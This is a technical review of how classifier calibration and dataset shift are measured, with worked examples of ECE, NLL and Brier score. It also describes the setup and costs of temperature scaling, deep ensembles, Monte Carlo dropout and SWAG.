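# Calibration and dataset-shift performance of SWAG compared with deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling

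## Measuring calibration and dataset shift

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, such as tumor and healthy tissue, and predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters when decisions depend on the model's confidence. A hospital might send every low-confidence diagnosis to a doctor, and a self-driving car might rely on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. Neither plan works if the network is wrong a third of the time at confidence 0.95.

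Work from 2005 found that neural networks' probabilities were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small five-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and also with batch normalization (a step that rescales signals inside the network) and weaker penalties on large weights. They offered a plausible explanation but did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still improve its score by increasing confidence, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so.

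Newer architectures have changed this somewhat. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two of them, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, combined high accuracy with good calibration on images. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) judge that later architectures only partly correct overconfidence. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods that adjust a finished model's probabilities, also suggests that calibration can still be improved. In 20 experiments on multiclass image tasks, using older networks and newer transformers, the unadjusted model won fewer than a fifth of its comparisons with the adjustment methods.

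Research on this problem often uses four remedies. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's outputs by one number, tuned on validation data, before converting them to probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions made with different units of the network randomly switched off at test time. SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, fits a Gaussian distribution to weights from late in one training run, samples networks from it and averages their predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. The usual baseline, which papers label SGD, vanilla or MAP, is a single network trained once and used without modification.

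### From output scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers, called logits, which can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, but confidence rises by 20 percentage points. A network can therefore be very accurate and still have poorly calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling can shrink the scores to lower confidence without changing the predicted class.

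Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its accuracy exceeds its confidence. One model can be both, for instance overconfident in its surest answers and underconfident in its hesitant ones. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, consider overconfidence the worse fault in practice, because people use high confidence as a reason to trust a prediction.

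The definition applies to groups of predictions, not single ones, so testing a confidence of 0.8 means checking whether 80% of the predictions made with that confidence are correct. It also covers only the predicted class. A model could meet it perfectly and still divide the remaining 0.2 badly among the other classes, which matters to a doctor who wants to know the second most likely diagnosis. Full calibration is a stronger condition that requires the probabilities for all classes to match how often those classes occur. Most comparisons of the four methods measure only the calibration of the predicted class.

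### What the models are tested on

The easiest test uses data like the training set, usually images held back from the same collection. Many papers call such data i.i.d. or in-domain. Most of it comes from three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has small color images in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet, as these studies use it, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

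A model that is well calibrated on held-back images may be poorly calibrated once the inputs change. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and the easiest way to produce it is to corrupt the test images deliberately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the test images of CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to test models on kinds of damage that were absent from their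 training data.

Corruptions such as fog leave an image's true label unchanged, so researchers can compute accuracy and every measure of calibration exactly as on clean images, and track how they change as severity rises. This control made the corrupted sets popular. Their averages need some care, though, because papers use different corruption types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption for each family. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 16 types at five severities, 80 versions in all, while Seligmann and colleagues tested severities 1, 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10-C.

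In real use, by contrast, shift occurs when a wildlife survey installs new cameras, or when a model trained on slides from a few hospitals is used in another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets of this kind, including 203,029 camera-trap photographs from 323 cameras, tissue slides from five hospitals, and satellite images sorted by year and region. The paper distinguishes two kinds of shift. In the first, the test data come from places or times absent from training, such as a new hospital. In the second, every group is present in training but in different proportions, and the model does worse on the rare ones. In the paper's example, a land-use classifier reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. Some datasets combine both kinds.

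They also warn that robustness to artificial shifts need not carry over to natural ones. Models that withstand image corruptions can fail on a new dataset, and one method that helped on a standard image set consistently lowered performance on satellite images. A ranking of methods on CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on data from a new hospital. WILDS overrepresents harmful shifts, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where the shift clearly lowered performance and excluded several where it did not, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different locations. Results on WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often a change of place or year will lower performance.

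Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, another photograph collection, in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, the paper that introduced SWAG. The two datasets have similar classes, but their images come from different sources, so the shift is somewhere between artificial and natural.

Unknown-class inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, fed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes whatever the input is, so the network cannot predict "none of these" and every prediction it makes is wrong. The ordinary calibration measures do not apply because none of the available classes is correct. Researchers instead check whether confidence drops, or whether the entropy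 of the prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, rises. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" for both unknown-class inputs and shifted images of known classes, so a reader has to check which of the two a result concerns.

On shifted data with known classes, accuracy usually falls, and no method can be expected to prevent that entirely. Ovadia and colleagues would like confidence to fall with it, so that a user can tell from the probabilities that the model has become less reliable.

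### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Calibration is commonly measured by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, say 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Bins are needed because no test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 confidence to check their accuracy directly. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

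Maddox and colleagues plotted confidence minus accuracy in their reliability diagrams for SWAG, so overconfident predictions appear above the reference line. Other papers' diagrams show them below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

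Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of predictions in the bin that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of predictions behind it. Signed ECE, which Seligmann and colleagues used in their study of WILDS, drops the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

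A negative value means that the model is overconfident on the whole, a positive one that it is underconfident.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions using only two confidence levels, first on familiar data and then on shifted data, and that the shift doesn't change its confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right on familiar data | Right after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 (accuracy 0.90) | 42 (accuracy 0.70) |
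| 0.65 | 40 | 28 (accuracy 0.70) | 18 (accuracy 0.45) |

On familiar data, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.05 in both groups, but the first group is overconfident and the second is underconfident. ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Signed ECE is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.01, which looks almost perfect because the two errors mostly cancel. After the shift, both groups are overconfident, with gaps of 0.25 and 0.20, so ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23 and signed ECE falls to −0.23.

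Errors in opposite directions can cancel in signed ECE, which is the reason to report both it and ECE. Seligmann and colleagues report both and found that the two usually have nearly the same size, since most models err in one direction almost throughout. The bins drop out of the sum for signed ECE, leaving overall accuracy minus average confidence. In the example, that is 0.82 − 0.83 before the shift and 0.60 − 0.83 after it. Signed ECE can therefore be compared directly between papers that use different bins, though ECE cannot.

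### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If 90% of a set of tissue slides are healthy, a model that returns "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for every slide has an accuracy of 0.9 and an ECE of zero, but it never finds a tumor. On CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image also has an ECE of zero. Always returning the class frequencies satisfies the definition of calibration because a calibrated model doesn't have to distinguish one input from another.

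Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast scores as well in expectation. The two commonly used here are negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. ECE, signed ECE and entropy are not proper scoring rules.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

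$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability given to the true class $y_i$ of input $i$. Lower is better. To see why it is proper, imagine an event that truly happens 70% of the time. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.61 on average. Reporting 0.9 costs 0.76 and reporting 0.5 costs 0.69, so exaggeration and false modesty both lose.

NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. With two classes, a wrong answer at confidence 0.99 leaves probability 0.01 for the true class, so its loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.61. A wrong answer at 0.80 has a loss of −ln 0.20 = 1.61. When the answer is right, raising confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 reduces the loss only from 0.22 to 0.01. If the 100 predictions in the table came from a two-class problem, NLL would be 0.45 on familiar data and 0.87 after the shift. Always predicting 0.5 gives an NLL of 0.69, so after the shift the model scores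 worse than this baseline even though 60% of its answers are right. About three fifths of its total loss comes from the 18 errors made at confidence 0.95.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_i(k) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

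The Brier score penalizes extreme errors less than NLL does. The two wrong answers above score 0.98 and 0.64, and no answer can score more than 1 in a two-class problem, whereas NLL has no upper limit. A single probability of zero on a true class makes NLL infinite. For that reason, Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as the main metric in CalArena, and Ovadia and colleagues caution that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities. The Brier score's upper limit is a drawback, however, for anyone particularly concerned about confident mistakes. Some authors leave out the division by $K$, which makes their Brier scores ten times larger on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times larger on ImageNet.

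Both scores combine calibration with the ability to tell classes apart. The Brier score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are. Resolution measures how far predictions move away from those base rates in an informative way, and reliability is the calibration error. The model that always predicts "healthy" with probability 0.9 has a reliability term of zero, which is ideal, and a resolution of zero, which is as bad as possible, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

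Because these scores mix accuracy with calibration, a better score does not by itself prove better calibration. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy across their models. When a deep ensemble has a lower NLL than a single network, part of the gain may therefore come from higher accuracy. But NLL can also worsen as accuracy improves. During one training run on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error fall from 29% to 27% while its NLL on the same test images got worse. Temperature scaling avoids this ambiguity because it transforms the probabilities one-to-one and keeps their order, so it cannot add or destroy information about the classes. Any improvement it makes in NLL or Brier score is an improvement in calibration. Temperature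 also shifts NLL enough to change how methods rank, so some studies tune it for every method before comparing them.

### How far to trust an ECE value

ECE depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the number of bins. Putting all 100 familiar-data predictions from the table into a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.05 to 0.01, because the opposite errors cancel. Splitting a bin in two can raise ECE but never lower it, so 20 equal-width bins always give at least as high a value as ten on the same predictions. Maddox and colleagues used 20 bins in the SWAG paper, Seligmann and colleagues used ten of equal width in the WILDS study, and CalArena uses 15.

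Using more bins creates a different problem, because each bin then holds fewer predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.024 between accuracy and confidence. With 25 predictions, the gap roughly doubles. ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so they do not cancel across bins, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that any estimate must account for both sampling noise and opposite gaps hidden within a bin. Adding bins reduces the second error but increases the first, so no number of bins removes both.

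The placement of the bins also matters. Equal-width bins work poorly for a confident network because most of its predictions fall into the top one or two. Bins with equal numbers of predictions are narrower where predictions are concentrated, and *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) recommends them as less biased. Ashukha and colleagues tried a measure that uses equal-count bins, covers all classes and ignores probabilities below a small cutoff, but on CIFAR-100 the ranking of methods still changed with the number of bins and the cutoff. Their more serious objection is that the bias of such measures can differ between models, so using the same bins for every method does not guarantee a fair comparison.

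*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that no estimator of squared calibration error in two-class problems is accurate for every distribution of data. If a model can output any value in some small range around $c$, then for every estimator there is some distribution on which its average result is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the test set. At $c = 0.5$ this bound is 0.125. The bound exists because two predictions almost never have exactly the same probability, so the data cannot rule out a true accuracy that varies wildly between neighboring values. Estimating the error therefore requires some assumption of smoothness, which binning makes implicitly.

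Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, has no bins to choose. It sorts the predictions by probability, takes each outcome (1 or 0) minus its predicted probability, multiplies every such difference by that of its neighbor and averages the products:

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i - Z_i)(Y_{i+1} - Z_{i+1})$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th smallest predicted probability and $Y_i$ is its outcome. If the model is calibrated, neighboring differences $Y_i - Z_i$ are independent with mean zero, so their products average to zero. If the predictions in some region are too high, neighboring differences there tend to be negative and their products positive. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is only slightly too low when miscalibration varies smoothly with the prediction. However, the assumption-free guarantee is loose. For 10,000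 test predictions, it gives a 95% margin of about 0.03, while a constant gap of 0.05 between prediction and outcome contributes only 0.0025 on this squared scale. The estimate's typical error is much smaller than this margin.

In August 2025, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* still described the choice among the many calibration-error estimators as unsettled for test sets of ordinary size. The estimators are hard to compare because nobody knows the true calibration error of a real model. For V-ECE, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of real classifiers on tabular data, learned how often each prediction came true, and drew new labels at random from those learned rates. This gave them the exact true error, so they could check 17 estimators on 176 two-class models and five on 168 models with more classes.

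V-ECE estimates how much a suitable score would improve if the model were recalibrated as well as possible. It learns a correction on part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest, so a poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average. In the two-class tests, its variants overestimated the true value in 13 to 34% of cases, while most estimators that fit and measure on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated it in 69 to 98%. V-ECE was also the most accurate estimator for problems with more than two classes, though its estimates there were typically only about 70% of the true absolute error.

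Binned ECE performed better than its reputation suggests. For the plain absolute error in two-class problems, binned ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE, and binned estimators ranked models better. These were models of tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so the result may not carry over to image networks. It does suggest that much of the trouble with ECE comes from carelessly chosen bins.

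V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In the worked example on familiar data, overconfidence is 0.03 and underconfidence is 0.02. Their sum is the ECE of 0.05, and underconfidence minus overconfidence is the signed value of −0.01.

Calibration error would be a poor criterion for choosing a method even if it could be estimated perfectly, because a method can achieve low error by always predicting the class frequencies, whatever the input. In CalArena, which covers nearly 2,000 experiments, correction methods that bin predictions ranked well on 15-bin ECE but often worsened the Brier score. They improved measured calibration by discarding some of the distinctions between inputs. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by Brier score and keep ECE as a diagnostic.

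The choice of bins matters most when the differences in ECE are small. On familiar data, the methods may differ by a hundredth or two, and a different set of bins could reverse their order. The choice matters less after a serious shift, which can open a large gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, because ECE can never be smaller than that gap. In the worked example, no choice of bins could bring ECE after the shift below 0.23.

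## Setting up each method and what it costs

Temperature scaling only adjusts the outputs of a trained network. SWAG, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average several predictions for each input, so they need more compute at prediction time.

### Temperature scaling

The method needs a trained network and a validation set, meaning labeled examples that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues point out that the set already used for tuning other settings will do. With $z_k$ as the network's score for class $k$, the new probabilities are

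$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is the same for every class and every input, and $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74 and raises the other two from 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.16 and 0.10. At very high temperatures all classes approach the same probability, and as $T$ approaches zero the top class's probability approaches 1.

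Accuracy cannot change, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps their order.

To fit the temperature, the user runs the network once over the validation set, saves the scores, and searches for the $T$ with the lowest NLL. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so the search has no false minima. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. At the best temperature, the NLL on the validation set equals the average entropy of the rescaled predictions, which is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. An overconfident network starts with an NLL above this entropy, and the fit raises $T$ until the two are equal.

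Mattei and Loureiro also describe a 2023 alternative that picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the validation set, which makes signed ECE zero. It performed about as well as fitting by NLL.

Training also minimizes NLL, but temperature scaling fits a single number to data not used in training, so it can hardly overfit. More flexible corrections overfit more easily. For example, matrix scaling multiplies the scores by a $K \times K$ matrix and adds a constant for each class. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had 10,100 parameters to fit to 5,000 validation images, and calibration got worse. Later versions with stronger penalties on the parameters are competitive, but they can still change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes it, so a more flexible correction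 must be nonlinear to guarantee the same accuracy.

Sometimes only probabilities are available, for example after averaging the outputs of an ensemble. The same method then works on the probabilities directly, by raising each to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

Fitting the temperature fails if the network makes no mistakes on the validation set. The NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit favors a model that is certain of every prediction. This can easily happen with a small validation set. A network with 97% accuracy has about a one in five chance of classifying all 50 examples correctly in a set of that size. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling never raises confidence, or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

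A more serious limitation is that the temperature depends only on the validation data. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. If a hospital uses the network on slides from a new scanner and the network becomes more overconfident, the temperature does not change. Refitting it requires labeled slides from the new scanner.

### Deep ensembles

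Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Researchers already used ensembles of networks to raise accuracy. The recipe is to train $M$ networks from different random initial weights, using a proper scoring rule as the training loss, and to average their probabilities:

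$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \dots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

Ordinary classifier training already minimizes negative log-likelihood (NLL), a proper scoring rule, so deep ensembles can use it unchanged. The paper also tested adversarial training, which adds inputs altered slightly to increase the loss. The ensembles of Seligmann and colleagues are simply independently trained single networks.

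Averaging can lower confidence when the members disagree. Suppose three networks give a slide probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of showing a tumor. The ensemble predicts a tumor with confidence 0.7. The members' confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, since the third predicts healthy tissue, and their average is 0.77. If all three had predicted a tumor, the ensemble's confidence would have equaled the average of theirs. So when every member makes the same mistake with high confidence, the ensemble does too. The same arithmetic applies to Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG.

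The main setting an ensemble adds is the number of members, and Seligmann and colleagues describe five to ten as typical. For their camera-trap task, they trained six networks and left out a different one in each of three evaluation runs, so they needed only six trainings to evaluate three ensembles of five. Any two of these ensembles share four members, so the variation between them probably understates how much ensembles with no shared members would differ.

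Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights begin much closer together than networks trained from scratch. In the same study, most tasks started with a network already trained on a related task. For the camera-trap photographs, all members started from the same ImageNet weights, with only a new last layer set at random.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was first used to reduce overfitting in training. At each training step, it sets each unit's output to zero with a probability called the dropout rate. At test time, the standard procedure keeps all units on, scales the weights down to compensate, and makes one prediction.

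Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept the random masks on at test time. The user runs the same input through the network $S$ times, each time with a new mask, and averages the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the trained weights with the connections from the dropped units set to zero. A network trained with dropout can be used this way without retraining, but one trained without it needs dropout layers added and a new training run.

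The theory behind the method is Bayesian. Many different settings of a network's weights $\theta$ fit the same training data $\mathcal{D}$, and Bayes' theorem gives each a probability:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data, and $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ measures how well the weights explain the data. The result, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, is the posterior. The Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

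$$p_{\text{Bayes}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over weights drawn from the posterior. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so practical methods sample weights from an approximate posterior and average the predictions. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout can be interpreted this way. When a network has dropout before every weight layer, training in effect brings the distribution of randomly masked networks as close as possible to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability model over functions.

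The main objection to this reading is that a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, and the dropout distribution need not. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) consider duplicating every training example. The average loss does not change, so the best weights stay the same, and the masks are just as random. A network trained on a thousand copies of the data would therefore express exactly as much uncertainty as one trained on a single copy. Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived and mention later work that tunes the dropout rate to the data. Their proof also keeps the penalty on large weights fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, that penalty should shrink as the dataset grows, so the weights could change, but a dropout rate chosen by hand would still not respond to the amount of data.

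Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested MC dropout's approximation of the posterior on a regression problem with ten weights, small enough to calculate the true posterior. They masked individual weights, so each was either on or off. This allowed 1,024 different models, none of which had generated the data. The dropout distribution therefore gave the true model a probability of zero, while the Gaussian approximations they tried did not. The masking determined the positions of the 1,024 models, regardless of what the data left uncertain.

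Both criticisms undermine the claim that dropout measures uncertainty about the weights, but they are less relevant to calibration. A deep ensemble would also fail the second test, because it consists of a handful of fixed models. Experiments are needed to determine whether the averaged probabilities match accuracy.

In practice, the dropout rate is the most important setting. At zero, all passes are identical and the method reduces to a single network, while too high a rate removes too much of the network's capacity. Maddox and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and chose by validation performance. A rate of 0.05 worked best on VGG-16 and WideResNet-28x10, but none of the three gave reasonable results on PreResNet-164. Seligmann and colleagues used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with dropout after every linear and convolutional layer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering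 Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, found that the method's uncertainty estimates were unstable and depended on the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network. A rate taken from another paper may therefore need retuning.

### SWAG

SWAG estimates the posterior over a network's weights from the sets of weights reached late in a single training run. Ordinary training keeps only the last set. SWAG extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which uses only the mean of the late sets.

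Training usually lowers the learning rate, the size of each weight update, until the weights settle. For SWA and SWAG, the user takes a network that is already well trained and continues with a constant, fairly high learning rate. The weights then keep moving around a region of good solutions. At regular intervals, often once per epoch (one pass through the training data), the algorithm takes a snapshot $\theta_i$ of all the weights. It keeps two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares. After $n$ snapshots these are

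$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i, \qquad \overline{\theta^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i^2$$

The first is the SWA solution and becomes the center of the Gaussian. Together they give the variance of each weight:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(\overline{\theta^2} - \bar{\theta}^{\,2}\bigr)$$

This diagonal matrix treats every weight as independent of the others. In reality weights move together, because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. A full covariance matrix would record all these relationships, but for a network with 10 million weights it would have $10^{14}$ entries. SWAG instead stores the last $K$ deviations from the mean as the columns of a matrix $D$ and uses

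$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\,D D^{\top}$$

The number $K$ is called the rank, and here it no longer means the number of classes. The final mean is unknown while training continues, so each column is $\theta_i$ minus the running mean at that moment. Both matrices include the variances of the individual weights, so Maddox and colleagues take half of their sum. The approximate posterior is

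$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\bar{\theta},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Consider a network with just two weights and three snapshots, (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). The mean is (1.0, 2.0). For simplicity, take the deviations from this final mean: (0, 0), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). The diagonal part gives each weight a variance of 0.08/3 = 0.027. The low-rank part, with $K = 3$, has variances of 0.08/2 = 0.04 and a covariance of −0.04. Half the sum is

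$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.033 & -0.02 \\ -0.02 & 0.033 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative covariance reflects that one weight rose whenever the other fell. The diagonal part alone would make (1.2, 2.2) exactly as likely a sample as the snapshot (1.2, 1.8). Under the combined matrix, the density is about nine times higher at (1.2, 1.8) than at (1.2, 2.2). The combined matrix has a correlation of −0.6, which is weaker than the snapshots' own correlation of −1, since they lie on a straight line. The actual algorithm uses deviations from the running mean, which would give variances of 0.026 and a covariance of −0.0125.

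To draw a new network, SWAG never has to build the large covariance matrix. It uses two vectors of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \bar{\theta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D z_2$$

The user draws $S$ networks in this way, runs the input through each and averages the probabilities.

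Networks with batch normalization need one more step. Their normalization layers store the typical mean and variance of the signals inside the network, and these values are wrong for newly drawn weights. Maddox and colleagues recompute them by running training data through each sampled network. For ImageNet, they used a random 10% of the training images for each sampled network. Skipping the update on CIFAR-100 made NLL clearly worse. Seligmann and colleagues avoided the step by normalizing each test batch with its own mean and variance, which adds no computation but makes a prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch.

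The theoretical case for SWAG is incomplete. Earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, the weights visited by this kind of training are distributed like the posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that these conditions do not hold for deep networks. One condition is that the loss is bowl-shaped around the solution, but their 164-layer network still had a direction in which the loss curved downward at the end of training. When they plotted the loss along the main directions of the fitted Gaussian, the region of low loss was wide where SWAG had a large variance. This supports the approximation only in the few directions along which the weights moved, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most others. The Gaussian also describes only the area around one solution, so some researchers combine several separately trained SWAG models into an ensemble called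 MultiSWAG.

### Choosing SWAG's settings

A higher learning rate spreads the snapshots further apart, which widens the Gaussian. Maddox and colleagues tried a theoretical formula for the ideal rate on two networks trained on CIFAR-100, but it gave rates at least ten times too large to use. They recommend choosing the rate by NLL on a validation set. They did not publish a comparison of different rates, but they did multiply the finished covariance by various constants, which imitates a wider or narrower spread of snapshots. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, factors below 1 worked better, with 0.25 and 0.5 best. Over several repetitions, 0.5 did best, and the SWAG formula already includes this factor. The test does not fully replace a comparison of learning rates, since a different rate could also change the center and shape of the Gaussian.

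The test of the rank used a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, with snapshots taken from epoch 161 onward and 30 samples averaged. It compared a rank of 20 with one allowed to grow to 140. Even a low rank was enough to match the accuracy of SWA. But the covariance matters mainly for the probabilities, and the published comparison is of accuracy, so it is unclear whether a higher rank would improve calibration.

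The number of samples had a clearer effect. On the WideResNet with a rank of 20, about three samples matched the NLL of the plain SWA network, but stable accuracy required about 30. Each additional sample helps less, because the random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

Maddox and colleagues used rank 20 and 30 samples for all their image experiments. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained for 300 epochs and took one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160. On ImageNet, they started from published pretrained networks and trained for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, taking four snapshots per epoch. The tests of individual settings all used CIFAR-100, so they are weak evidence about the best settings for other data.

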